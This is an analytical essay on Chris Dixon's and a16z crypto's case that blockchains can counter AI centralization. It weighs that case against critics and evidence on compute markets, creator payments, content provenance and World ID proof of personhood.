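# How a16z crypto and Chris Dixon argue that blockchains can counter AI centralization

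## What do Chris Dixon and a16z crypto argue?

Chris Dixon, an American venture capitalist, argues that artificial intelligence will concentrate power over the internet in a few companies, and that blockchains can counter this. He is a general partner at the Silicon Valley investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z. According to the biography with Dixon's *Millions of Profitable Niches* (2024), a book excerpt on the writer Tim Ferriss's blog, he joined the firm in 2013 after founding and selling two startups, and founded its crypto fund, a16z crypto, in 2018. Investors had committed more than $7 billion to the fund by early 2024, and the firm renamed it a16z Frontier in October 2026.

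Dixon set out his case in the book *Read Write Own*, published in January 2024, and has repeated it since in op-eds and interviews. He objects to AI centralization, the concentration of AI models, computing power, data and revenue in a few companies. Most of the book, however, is about an older complaint against social networks and app stores. Dixon expects AI to make that existing problem worse, so his argument about AI depends on his argument about platforms.

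### Blockchains, tokens and smart contracts

a16z crypto's *Blockchain & internet glossary (A–Z)* starts from an ordinary bank account, where the bank keeps the balance and updates it when the customer spends $20. On a blockchain, many computers do this job instead of a single institution. Each holds a copy of the record and accepts a change only if it follows common rules. Users authorize changes by signing them with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The glossary explains that working out the private key from the public one takes vast amounts of computing power, and the security of the system depends on that difficulty. The operators of the computers must also put something at stake, so that no one can cheaply take over the network. Bitcoin's operators use electricity for computation ("proof of work"), while those on Ethereum, a blockchain launched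 in 2015 on which anyone can run programs, lock up money ("proof of stake").

A token is a unit on such a record that its holder controls. It can serve as money, as a share in a network or as a right to vote on the network's rules. Some tokens are interchangeable, like coins; others, called NFTs, are unique and can stand for a particular artwork or ticket. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold tokens and pay them out by fixed rules. Dixon called it "literally a piece of code that owns tokens and money" in *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen recorded in March 2025 for Conversations with Tyler.

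Whoever owns an ordinary computer can change its software at any time, so users of an online service depend on its owner's goodwill. In *Read Write Own*, Dixon claims that blockchains reverse this relationship between hardware and software and can "establish inviolable rules in software." A network's founders could then make promises they cannot take back, such as low fees or a vote for users.

### Three kinds of network

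Dixon starts from the claim that a network's design determines who gets the money and control. He sorts networks into three kinds, each with its own era. Protocol networks, such as email and the web, are open standards that no company owns. They dominated from about 1990 to 2005, when most people went online to read. Corporate networks, such as Facebook and YouTube, belong to companies and let anyone publish. They dominated from about 2006 to 2020. Blockchain networks are services that run on a blockchain and let users own a stake in them, which is the "own" in the title of his book, *Read Write Own*.

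The corporate era left the internet very concentrated. By Dixon's figures, 95 percent of web visits to social networks go to the largest 1 percent of them, and Apple and Google together hold more than 95 percent of the app store market outside China.

Dixon's main example of companies beating open standards is RSS, a standard through which a website publishes a feed of its new posts and readers follow it in any program. Around 2008, he told Cowen, it was a serious contender to become the standard underlying services like Twitter and YouTube. In 2007, a video blogger could publish through RSS and pay for her own hosting, which is expensive for video, or upload to YouTube for free. YouTube could afford to host videos for free because investors expected each market to have one winner and funded its attempt to become that winner. RSS had no such backer. Cowen pressed Dixon on whether listeners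 were simply better off with YouTube's search and recommendations, and Dixon agreed: "These services won because they were better."

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks this history omits a cause. In *Read Write Own, Reviewed*, he points out that the internet was closed to commercial use until 1995, and that antitrust enforcement against IBM had earlier opened the software market to Microsoft. He argues that the platforms of the 2010s grew after the US government had largely stopped enforcing antitrust law, so they were free to buy their competitors. The two explanations are compatible, since a platform can win users with subsidies and then remove rivals by buying them, but they suggest different remedies. Dixon accepts some role for regulation but warns that compliance costs favor large companies, so he seeks the remedy in network design.

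Dixon argues that tech platforms follow an "attract-extract cycle". A company first courts users, creators and outside developers with perks. As people join, the service becomes more useful to everyone on it (a network effect), and leaving means losing one's audience. When growth slows, the company starts extracting money from people who can no longer easily leave. Facebook and Twitter, for example, invited outside developers to build on their platforms, then cut them off in the early 2010s. In *Big Tech killed the internet*, a Financial Times op-ed, Dixon attributes this switch to competition rather than bad character, arguing that a company that declines to make it will lose to one that does.

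Dixon argues that a blockchain network can escape the cycle without repeating the failure of RSS, because it combines the public benefits of a protocol with the funds of a company. Its smart contracts hold a treasury of tokens, which can pay developers and subsidize hosting as YouTube's investors did. A shared record makes it easy to search and follow people across the whole network, which is awkward on systems split over many servers. Fees are low, and the code is meant to keep them low.

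### What a take rate costs a creator

The economic core of the book is the take rate, the share of the money passing through a network that its operator keeps. Dixon likes to illustrate it with a 2008 essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, who predicted that an artist could live from 1,000 true fans. If each fan pays $10 a month, they bring in $120,000 a year. How much of that reaches the artist depends on who stands in between:

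| Take rate | Example | Creator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | YouTube, as Dixon rounded it for Cowen | $60,000 |
| 45% | YouTube, in the book | $66,000 |
| 30% | Spotify, before the music labels' share | $84,000 |
| 10% | Substack, a newsletter company | $108,000 |
| 2.5% | OpenSea, a market for NFTs | $117,000 |

The rates for Substack and OpenSea come from the book as reported by Karpf, who says Dixon considers both suitably low. The comparison is rough, because YouTube shares advertising revenue while OpenSea takes a commission on sales. Substack is also an awkward example for Dixon because it is an ordinary company with no blockchain, yet moving from YouTube to Substack gains the artist $42,000, while moving from Substack to OpenSea gains only another $9,000. A reader who commented under the Ferriss excerpt reported being on track for more than $50,000 a year from about 150 paying Substack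 subscribers.

Dixon extends the calculation to the five largest social networks, which take in about $150 billion a year and pay out about $20 billion, nearly all of it from YouTube. At a take rate of 10 percent, they would keep $15 billion, and an extra $115 billion would go to creators and other participants, enough for almost two million jobs at the average American salary. He presents this as back-of-the-envelope math, and it favors his argument by assuming that revenue would stay the same under a different design and that $15 billion would cover the operators' costs, including the video hosting he elsewhere calls very expensive.

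Karpf also objects to the concept of a take rate. Dixon assigns Facebook a rate of 100 percent because it shares no advertising revenue with users, but Facebook gives people a free service and sells advertisements beside it, rather than taking a cut of a sale between two parties. Karpf thinks OpenSea charges little because nobody would trade there at 15 to 30 percent, not because it uses a blockchain. Low fees also don't guarantee success. In a16z crypto's *Going from web 2 to web 3*, which made an early version of the book's argument, Dixon cited the social platform BitClout as an example of an effective take rate well below 10 percent. In 2024, Roberts's *In ‘Read Write Own,’ venture capitalist Chris Dixon makes a serious case*, a mostly admiring review in Fortune, counted BitClout among crypto's high-profile failures.

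### From platforms to AI

Dixon is enthusiastic about AI as a technology but worries about who will own it. In the book he writes that it "tends to favor well-capitalized companies with large accumulations of data," and he told Cowen that AI, "left unchecked on its current trajectory," would probably bring further consolidation. He proposes blockchains as a counterweight because they move money and control toward the edges of a network.

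Dixon's second argument is that AI could concentrate the internet by taking readers away from websites. For about 25 years, websites have let search engines quote snippets of their pages in return for visitors, to whom they could show advertisements or sell subscriptions. Dixon calls this the internet's implicit covenant. A chatbot that answers questions itself sends no visitors back. On Conversations with Tyler, he gave the example of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and on whose board he once sat. AI companies trained their systems on its pages, programmers began asking those systems instead, and traffic fell by perhaps 80 percent, by his own rough estimate. He fears the internet could end up with only five to ten services, like American television in the 1970s with its four channels.

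a16z crypto's *Blockchain innovation will put an AI-powered internet back into users' hands*, an essay first published in Wired UK in December 2024, gives the most concise version of the whole case. It opens by predicting that AI will end "the internet as we've known it" rather than the world. Besides the broken covenant and the advantage of companies that can afford the most data and computing power, the essay warns of deepfakes and bots that will make people doubt what they see online. It says government regulation could help but might slow innovation, and therefore argues that "AI needs blockchain-enabled computing."

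The essay and Dixon's interviews make four promises. Users would share ownership of online services and AI infrastructure, holding tokens and voting on rules that a few companies now set. Creators could set the terms on which AI systems use their work and, as Dixon suggested in McKinsey's *Author Talks*, bargain with AI companies as a group. A blockchain could store a digital fingerprint of a photograph or recording when someone makes it, so that others could detect later tampering and trace where the file came from. People could also carry cryptographic proof that they are human, such as World ID provides after an iris scan, so that others could tell them from bots.

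Dixon also sees counterweights to AI centralization other than blockchains. When Cowen asked about politics, Dixon said the one thing he would pick to improve the future of AI was strong open-source AI, which people can inspect and governments can adapt. He also thought it possible that large models would become a commodity, with many suppliers and few secrets, and cited the small Chinese team behind DeepSeek. If that happens, control over the models would spread without tokens, and the case for blockchains would have to rest on other layers, such as computing power and distribution.

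### Can anyone break the rules?

All four promises depend to some degree on the claim that a blockchain's rules can't be broken. Dixon's slogan for this is "can't be evil," meant as an improvement on Google's old motto, "Don't be evil." He told McKinsey that a blockchain can encode a promise about fees "in a way that can never change."

Molly White, a prominent critic of the crypto industry, rejects this in *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, a review in her newsletter, Citation Needed. She replies that blockchains' code can and regularly does change, and that Dixon admits this when he describes communities agreeing on software changes. She is right, and a16z crypto's own glossary includes the example of Ethereum's move from proof of work to proof of stake, in which its community replaced the procedure its computers use to agree on the record.

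A weaker version of the claim survives. Nobody can rewrite Ethereum's rules alone, whereas Twitter's managers could shut out developers on their own. The promise is then about who must consent to a change, as in a constitution, and its value depends on how widely the votes are spread. White's second objection applies to this version, since it holds that a community vote need not reflect what each member wants and that a faction can capture it. *Chris Dixon, the philosopher king of crypto, makes a fresh case* (Schwartz, 2024) describes a dispute over Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts and whose token holders vote on its rules. Andreessen Horowitz backed an unpopular proposal to build on LayerZero, a company in its portfolio, rather than on a competitor. Critics accused the firm of in effect owning Uniswap, and it replied that it had distributed tokens to student clubs and nonprofits.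 The episode shows how one large holder can become the kind of gatekeeper Dixon wants to remove, though it does not prove that a faction captured the vote.

Less of a blockchain network can also be fixed in advance the more it is able to act like a company. If its treasury is to compete with YouTube's budget, people must decide which developers to pay and how much hosting to subsidize, and they must change those decisions as the market changes.

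Competition also restrains fees. In the LessWrong discussion *Chris Dixon's crypto claims are logically flimsy*, a defender of Dixon's view notes that smart contract code is public, so people who dislike a program's take rate can copy the program and charge less, citing Uniswap and its rival Sushiswap as an example. Facebook is different because nobody may copy its code and data. However, copying a program does not automatically bring over its users, which matters because of the network effects Dixon himself describes.

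The rules also depend on cryptography. Dixon told McKinsey that no one had ever hacked Bitcoin, Ethereum or any other major blockchain, and that thefts and frauds had occurred at the businesses around them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the effect on blockchains is unknown.

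### Why has it taken so long?

White also disputes the premise that open standards have failed. Dixon treats RSS as dead, but White reads her feeds several times a day, and much of the podcast industry runs on RSS. Dixon was more careful with Cowen, saying that RSS survives "in a very niche way." He and White agree on most of the facts but differ over what counts as success. Dixon wants a network that can displace Facebook, and RSS did fail by that standard. White thinks it is enough for an open standard to work for its users, and she sees no reason to dismiss protocols for failing a test that blockchains have not passed either. She finds no blockchain project in the book that has provided a non-speculative service at scale, and she considers the nearest candidate, the wireless network Helium, a failure. Roberts, who liked the book far more, complained that Dixon never explains why such an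 obvious solution is taking so long to catch on.

Dixon answers that new kinds of computer can take decades to reach the public. Researchers published the first paper on artificial neural networks in 1943, and ChatGPT arrived in 2022. White replies that AI was waiting for better chips, while blockchains face no comparable hardware obstacle. That goes a little too far, because cost was an obstacle. In January 2024, Dixon asked Schwartz, "How many killer apps can you make when it costs $10 for a transaction?" But this defense works only while transactions are expensive. Fourteen months later, he told Cowen that newer systems had reached the industry's long-standing target of one second and one penny per transfer, and a popular social network on a blockchain had still not appeared.

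His other answer is composability, which lets programmers reuse one another's open code instead of writing the same components again. Cowen had asked whether a company with monopoly profits would innovate faster than a decentralized group. Dixon pointed to Linux, the free operating system, which was "an uncoordinated mess" in the 1990s and by his estimate now runs on more than 90 percent of machines. Linux is good evidence that loosely organized volunteers can outbuild a company, though they did it without tokens. It is much weaker evidence that open code spreads power, because Dixon's examples of where Linux won include Amazon's cloud service and Google's Android phones, and both companies are on his list of gatekeepers.

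Cowen then observed that nobody had urged him to try a new decentralized service in at least five years. Dixon conceded that blockchains had succeeded "mostly in financial applications," above all stablecoins, tokens that hold the value of a currency such as the dollar because their issuer keeps matching reserves. He had nearly given up on social networks. Three billion people use Facebook's apps, and even a much better alternative might not move them: "It may just be that some of the wars are fought, and they're over." This is a considerable retreat from the book, where social networks come first among the promising applications and are the source of the $115 billion figure. He now expects blockchains to spread where existing services work less well, as in payments, and he sees promising work in combining them with AI. By his own reasoning, the work with AI depends on reaching users before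 network effects lock them in there too.

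## Can blockchains spread control of AI and pay the people whose work it uses?

The AI industry is already about as concentrated as the platforms Dixon complains about. According to a16z crypto's *State of Crypto 2025* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic had 88 percent of the revenue of "AI-native" companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 63 percent of the market for cloud infrastructure, the computing power that other businesses rent. Nvidia had 94 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs.

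MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the news site The Information put OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups at about 89 percent. That is one point higher than a16z crypto's earlier figure, but the two counts probably cover different companies, because The Information's own figure for six months earlier was 4.5 points lower. Hwang notes that The Information left out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, so the two firms' share of all AI revenue is smaller than 89 percent.

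The three cloud leaders' combined market share slipped a little, to 61 percent in the third quarter of 2026, based on Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Anthropic entered the top ten with 2 percent, so not all of the newcomers are outsiders. Ownership of AI chips is a better guide here, because much cloud spending has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

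Each blockchain proposal reaches only part of this structure:

| Layer | Who holds it now | Proposal aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, 94% of data-center GPUs | None |
| Computing power | Five firms, 71% of AI computing power | Decentralized compute networks |
| Models | Two firms, 89% of revenue among 34 startups | Decentralized training |
| Users' history and preferences | The company behind each chatbot | Portable context |
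| Text, images and music | Creators and publishers, many of them unpaid | Registries and small payments |

### Renting chips from strangers

A decentralized compute network is a market that pools chips from many owners and pays the owners in tokens. In a16z crypto's *AI x crypto crossovers*, Guy Wuollet, a partner at the fund, proposes pooling unused chips from gaming PCs and data centers. He expects the computing power to be cheap, because the chips would otherwise sit idle, and hard to censor, because no cloud company could cut a developer off.

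In a typical design, an owner registers a machine and deposits tokens as security. A customer describes a job, owners bid for it, and a smart contract holds the customer's payment while the winner does the work. The contract then releases the payment, or confiscates the deposit if the winner cheated.

The hard part is detecting whether a supplier cheated. A blockchain can record a claim that a machine ran a certain model, but it can't check the claim by itself because the machine is outside the blockchain. A dishonest supplier could run a smaller, cheaper model and keep the difference. The network could give every job to three suppliers and compare their answers, but this triples the cost, and machines that ran the right model may still disagree slightly because different chips round numbers differently.

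Random checks are cheaper. If the network repeats 5 percent of jobs and cheating saves an operator one cent per job, the deposit at risk must exceed 20 cents to make cheating unprofitable. Some chips can also sign a statement of what they ran, but customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is often Nvidia.

These markets suit work that splits into independent pieces, such as answering many users' questions with a small model. If one supplier drops out, another can take over its piece. The markets could give developers an alternative to the large clouds, though it would still run mostly on chips designed by Nvidia.

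### Training over the internet

Training a large model is harder to split up. A model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each step of training, many chips process different examples, calculate how the parameters should change, and combine their results before starting the next step.

For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of changes comes to 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A data-center link running at 400 gigabits per second moves that in about three seconds. A home connection that uploads at 100 megabits per second takes more than three hours, and at that pace 100,000 steps would take 36 years.

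Researchers get around this by having each participant train alone for a while and then exchange a compressed summary. If participants exchanged summaries once every 100 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, each exchange would take about two minutes over the same home connection. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective. Each participant must also hold the whole model, and 144 gigabytes is several times the memory of the best gaming cards. Splitting the model across machines would solve that problem but require more communication, so idle gaming PCs are poorly suited to large training runs.

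Developers have nevertheless trained sizable models this way. The table compares two of them with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in its own data centers. The last column estimates the computation used in training with a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each fragment of text.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Text fragments | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
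| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |

Covenant-72B, whose participants earned tokens through the Bittensor blockchain network, took about eight times as much computation to train as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. That is fast growth, but Covenant-72B used only an eightieth of the computation Meta had used for Llama 3.1 almost two years before. The gap to the leading models of 2026 is probably wider, though OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the figures needed to calculate it.

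### Open models and portable context

Decentralized training matters to Dixon because he worries that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, depend on the goodwill of a few companies. Those companies can't recall copies that people already have, but they can stop releasing new models. Prime Intellect's second model, INTELLECT-2 (2025), depended on such a release. Contributors around the world trained it, but they started from a 32-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released.

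A network that trained its own models from scratch would avoid this dependence, but it would need funding. Selling tokens can raise money at the start, but the holders will later want income, and it is difficult to charge for a model that anyone may copy.

Portable context is a more modest proposal, aimed at the chatbot companies' hold on their users. Context is what an AI system has learned about a person, such as current projects, writing style and preferred programming languages. In a16z crypto's list of use cases, the economist Scott Duke Kominers, a research partner at the fund, complains that people must rebuild this context whenever they change systems. He would store the key elements as digital assets on a blockchain, so that any AI system could load them at the start of a session. He thinks blockchains are "potentially the only solution" that commits everyone to working together.

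That claim seems too strong, because an ordinary file in an agreed format would also be portable. European data protection law already gives people a right to take personal data they have provided to one service and move it to another. A blockchain can't make rival companies accept a common format, which is the main obstacle. Because the record would be public and permanent, developers would also have to encrypt private information or store it elsewhere, and every AI company that loaded it could still read it. Even so, a common format of either kind would make it easier to leave a dominant chatbot, reducing the kind of lock-in that Dixon thinks ruined social networks.

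### Helium as a test

The best-known attempt to build physical infrastructure with tokens is Helium, a wireless network in which Andreessen Horowitz has invested. People install hotspots and earn newly issued tokens for providing coverage. Customers won't pay for a network without coverage, so the tokens give people a reason to build it before there are customers.

In her early 2024 review of Dixon's book, Molly White reported that Helium earned about $1,150 a month from the fees customers paid to send data. In late 2025, a16z crypto reported that the network had 1.4 million daily users and more than 111,000 hotspots, but gave no revenue figure. The later numbers are good evidence that tokens can get useful equipment built, and they weaken White's verdict that Helium had failed. They don't show whether customers now pay enough to support the hotspot owners without new tokens.

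Helium is also an easier case than AI. A phone needs only one nearby hotspot at a time, whereas the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results.

### Who controls the tokens?

If a few people hold most of a network's tokens, they can control it even when its hardware is spread across thousands of homes. In 2022, the analytics firm Chainalysis looked at ten large organizations governed by token votes and found that fewer than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power. Such counts are imprecise because one person can use many addresses and an exchange can hold many customers' tokens at one address. Still, this imprecision probably doesn't account for so much concentration, and the finding makes the dispute over Andreessen Horowitz's votes in Uniswap look less like an exception.

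The most successful part of crypto is also concentrated. Two stablecoins, Tether and USDC, make up 87 percent of the stablecoin supply, according to a16z crypto. The same publication counts a much lower share, 63 percent of the cloud market, among the "imbalances" in AI. The company behind each stablecoin can freeze the tokens at a given address, so a payment system built on them still has a gatekeeper.

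### Paying for an answer

The proposals for paying creators start from the broken covenant between websites and search engines. Websites have begun to defend themselves by barring AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The share of the 10,000 most popular sites that do so rose from about 9 percent in July 2024 to 37 percent a year or so later, according to a16z crypto. Sites usually use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it.

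The fund's partners would rather charge than block. Put together, their proposals have four steps:

1. A creator registers a work on a blockchain.
2. The entry states the terms on which AI systems may use it.
3. When a system gives an answer or helps to make a sale, software works out which sources contributed.
4. A smart contract divides the payment among them.

Suppose a user pays one cent for an answer that draws on 20 sources. An equal split gives each source 0.05 cents. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, offers a realistic figure for the cost of a transaction. It examined small automated payments on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase. The median payment was 0.6 cents, and the network fee took about a fifth of that, or 0.12 cents.

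At that rate, the fee for receiving the user's cent leaves 0.88 cents, or 0.044 cents for each of the 20 sources. Paying them in separate transactions would cost 2.4 cents, more than the user paid. The remedy is to let each source's shares add up before paying them out. A source would earn a dollar after contributing to about 2,300 such answers, and a fee of 0.12 cents hardly matters on a payment of that size. But somebody must keep the running totals in the meantime. Updating them on the blockchain after every answer incurs fees again, and keeping them in a company's database brings back the intermediary that creators were supposed to escape.

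Cheaper transactions could solve this, but they wouldn't help with the third step, deciding who contributed what. a16z crypto compares the idea to affiliate marketing, where a website earns a commission if a reader clicks its link and buys something. The click shows which website to pay. When a chatbot looks up pages before answering, its operator can log those pages, but creators have to trust the log. When the answer comes from what the model learned in training, there is no such log, because each work's influence is spread over billions of parameters.

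One could test a source's contribution by removing it and seeing whether the answer gets worse. But if two newspapers reported the same fact, removing either one would change nothing, so both would earn zero. The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages what each source adds to every possible combination of the others. It would give the two newspapers equal credit. With 20 sources there are 1,048,576 combinations, and for training data an exact calculation would require retraining the model for each one. Researchers therefore use approximations, which creators could reasonably dispute.

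Money also gives people a reason to cheat. If someone registered 19 copies of an article beside the original and the contract split the payment equally, the copyist would collect 95 percent. A blockchain can prove which file was registered first, but the person who registered it may not be the author. Liz Harkavy, who wrote the fund's proposal for revenue sharing, lists fair attribution and governance among the things such a system still needs. These are the difficult part, since any accounting program can divide a sum by agreed percentages.

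### What have people used so far?

Story Protocol, a specialized blockchain backed by Andreessen Horowitz, covers the first two steps. Creators can register works on it and attach licenses for reuse. a16z crypto points to *Emergence*, a science-fiction universe whose fans help invent the characters, with a registry built on Story recording who made what. This is a sensible use because all the participants have agreed to the rules. It doesn't help a writer whose books an AI company has copied without asking. a16z crypto also gives no figure for what creators have earned.

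There is much more evidence on payments, thanks to x402, a standard that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after 402, a long-unused web code meaning "payment required." Hodge (2026) explains in *Who's Actually Paying?* that a program requests something from a server, which replies with the code and a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed authorization to pay. An intermediary called the facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee. This lets AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, buy things without a person approving each purchase.

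Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 percent were for less than 10 cents, and a card fee can exceed a price that small. The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, which suggests that developers were using the wallets for real tasks.

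However, the number of payments is a poor measure of trade. Bitquery found that a single wallet on Base had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days. If the two firms count payments the same way, those make up nearly a tenth of Chainalysis's total. On Polygon, another blockchain, a few hundred payers sent a few dozen recipients 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent, or about $57,000 in total. The median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August 2026, and fewer than 6 percent of July's sellers made any sale in August. But about three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still trading a month later.

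Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, tried to estimate how much of the money came from AI agents. He started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. He excluded self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. Hodge admits that the method may miss agents that repeatedly buy the same service, because they look like ordinary scripts.

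So x402 shows that software can make tiny payments on a blockchain in large numbers. It provides little evidence about whether creators would get paid, because the typical purchases are computing power, live data and programming tools, sold by whoever runs the server. The system also isn't especially decentralized. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the money moved in USDC, and Bitquery traced nine in ten payments on Base to 20 relaying wallets with the same source of funds.

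### Routes that need no blockchain

Creators have so far received far more money through courts and contracts. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and more than 28 times the total Hodge counted on x402. The settlement also avoided the attribution problem because it paid for copying a book, so nobody had to show how much the book had influenced an answer. Its reach is limited, though, because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors' leverage came from the piracy.

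Licensing deals mostly benefit publishers large enough to negotiate, not bloggers with a few thousand readers. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

Charging crawlers could bring payments to smaller sites. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for much of the web, began testing such a service in July 2025. The service identifies a crawler, quotes the website's price, and blocks the crawler if its owner won't pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the website. This doesn't require a blockchain, though Cloudflare has also helped develop x402. a16z crypto proposes much the same arrangement with payment in crypto, and concedes that it would need either large-scale coordination or help from a company like Cloudflare.

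That concession matters for Dixon's hope that creators will bargain with AI companies as a group. A shared registry could make it cheaper to sign up thousands of small creators and pay them across borders than to negotiate one contract at a time. But AI companies will pay the group only if they can't take the work without paying, so its bargaining power depends on copyright law and on whoever can block their crawlers.

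## Can blockchains show where content came from and who is human?

Dixon's two remaining promises are that blockchains can prove where a recording came from and that an account belongs to a person. Both are about trust. The first depends on what a digital fingerprint can establish.

### Fingerprinting a file

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, which Bitcoin uses, always produces 256 bits. The same file gives the same number on every computer, while changing a single pixel flips about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The procedure has three steps:

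1. The camera or its owner computes the file's fingerprint.
2. The owner sends the fingerprint, but not the file, to a blockchain, which records it with the time.
3. Anyone who later receives a copy computes its fingerprint and looks for a match.

Registering files is affordable because a service can register many at once. It hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one number is left. It puts only that number on the blockchain. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, an owner needs just 20 hashes to show that a particular file was among a million.

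Suppose someone uses AI to fabricate a video of a mayor taking a bribe and registers it on a blockchain on 3 March. A week later, a journalist downloads a copy and finds that it matches the record. She now knows that the file existed on 3 March and hasn't been altered since, but not whether the mayor took a bribe. She also doesn't know whether the person who registered the video filmed it, since anyone with a copy can register it. A genuine video from a witness would have the same kind of record.

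The record does rule out backdating, which is useful when the dispute is about later tampering. In 2022, Starling Lab, a research center at Stanford and the University of Southern California, used blockchain records in a submission to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor about attacks on schools in Kharkiv, Ukraine. The investigators vouched for where the files came from, and the blockchain showed that the files hadn't changed since the records were made.

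Ordinary fingerprints also fail to match copies that nobody has tampered with. When a messaging app compresses a video, it looks the same to viewers, but its bytes change and so does its fingerprint. Most social platforms re-encode uploads, so a mismatch usually isn't evidence of tampering. A perceptual fingerprint, computed from features such as the pattern of light and dark areas, can still match after compression. But because it has to tolerate small differences, it may miss a swapped face in a crowd.

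The proposal from a16z crypto also mentions "attestations from trusted sources," which would provide most of the evidence of where content came from. If the BBC signs a statement that its own crew shot a video, viewers are relying on the BBC, and the signature is equally good evidence without a blockchain.

### Signatures without a blockchain

The main existing system for such signatures is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program attaches a record to the file and signs it with a private key. The record states what made the file and how it was changed, and includes a fingerprint of the content. Viewing software checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate comes from an approved issuer. If an editor crops the picture, the editing program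 adds a signed entry that refers to the old one. A platform that compresses a video could do the same, which would solve the re-encoding problem.

Leica released the first camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, and Nikon, Sony and Canon have since added them to some models. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach them to every photo from the built-in camera app. OpenAI attaches them to the images and videos its models generate. No blockchain registry has comparable support from manufacturers.

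The system's weak point is the platforms. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight of them. Only YouTube disclosed anything about its origin, and only in the video's description. Cameras can fail too. In September 2025, a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III would sign another camera's picture if he passed it through the multiple-exposure function. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

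A blockchain wouldn't have caught the Nikon error, because it would have recorded the mislabeled picture like any other. It could help somewhat when a platform strips the credentials, since a viewer could look up a perceptual fingerprint or hidden watermark in a public registry, but C2PA allows the same lookup in an ordinary database. A blockchain adds an entry that no database owner can quietly alter, which matters more to archives and courts than to someone scrolling through a feed.

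### Why make identities scarce?

Even perfect provenance would not solve the problem of fake accounts, because 10,000 bots can all share a genuine photo. *AI needs crypto*, an early 2026 essay from a16z crypto, argues that AI makes it easy for one actor to pose as thousands of customers or voters, while most online services assume that each account is one person. It claims that detection methods such as CAPTCHA puzzles "inevitably lose" because AI improves faster than the tests. It therefore proposes that services limit how many identities anyone can get, so that it is "easy to be one participant but persistently hard to be many."

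The claim about puzzles is sound. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved all the image challenges it met in a widely used version of Google's reCAPTCHA. "Inevitably" goes too far for detection in general, though, because websites also look for accounts that share servers or payment cards, or that act at the same moment, and more convincing text doesn't hide these signs. But these methods require tracking everyone, so even a service with good detection has a reason to want a private proof of personhood.

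### How World ID works

The essay's example is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded and Andreessen Horowitz has backed. People enroll at an Orb, a sphere built by World's parent company, Tools for Humanity. The Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and software turns the iris pattern into a string of bits called an iris code. According to longform.social, the Orb deletes the original images by default and World splits the iris codes across several servers. Each server holds only numbers that look random, and the servers can jointly compare codes without any of them holding a complete one. However, if enough operators colluded, they could reconstruct the codes.

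To check whether a newcomer is already enrolled, the servers count the bits in which the new code differs from each existing one. Codes from the same eye differ in relatively few bits, while codes from two strangers differ in about half. With 18 million people enrolled, the servers must make 18 million comparisons for each newcomer. To wrongly reject fewer than one newcomer in 1,000, the system must mistake two strangers for the same person less than once in 18 billion comparisons. Irises contain enough detail for this, but faces are much harder to tell apart at that scale.

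In World's original design, the person's phone then creates a secret number and sends a hash of it to a public list arranged as a Merkle tree. When a website requests proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, it shows that the person knows a secret whose hash is on the list. The website can therefore confirm that the visitor is enrolled, but can't identify which of the 18 million people it is.

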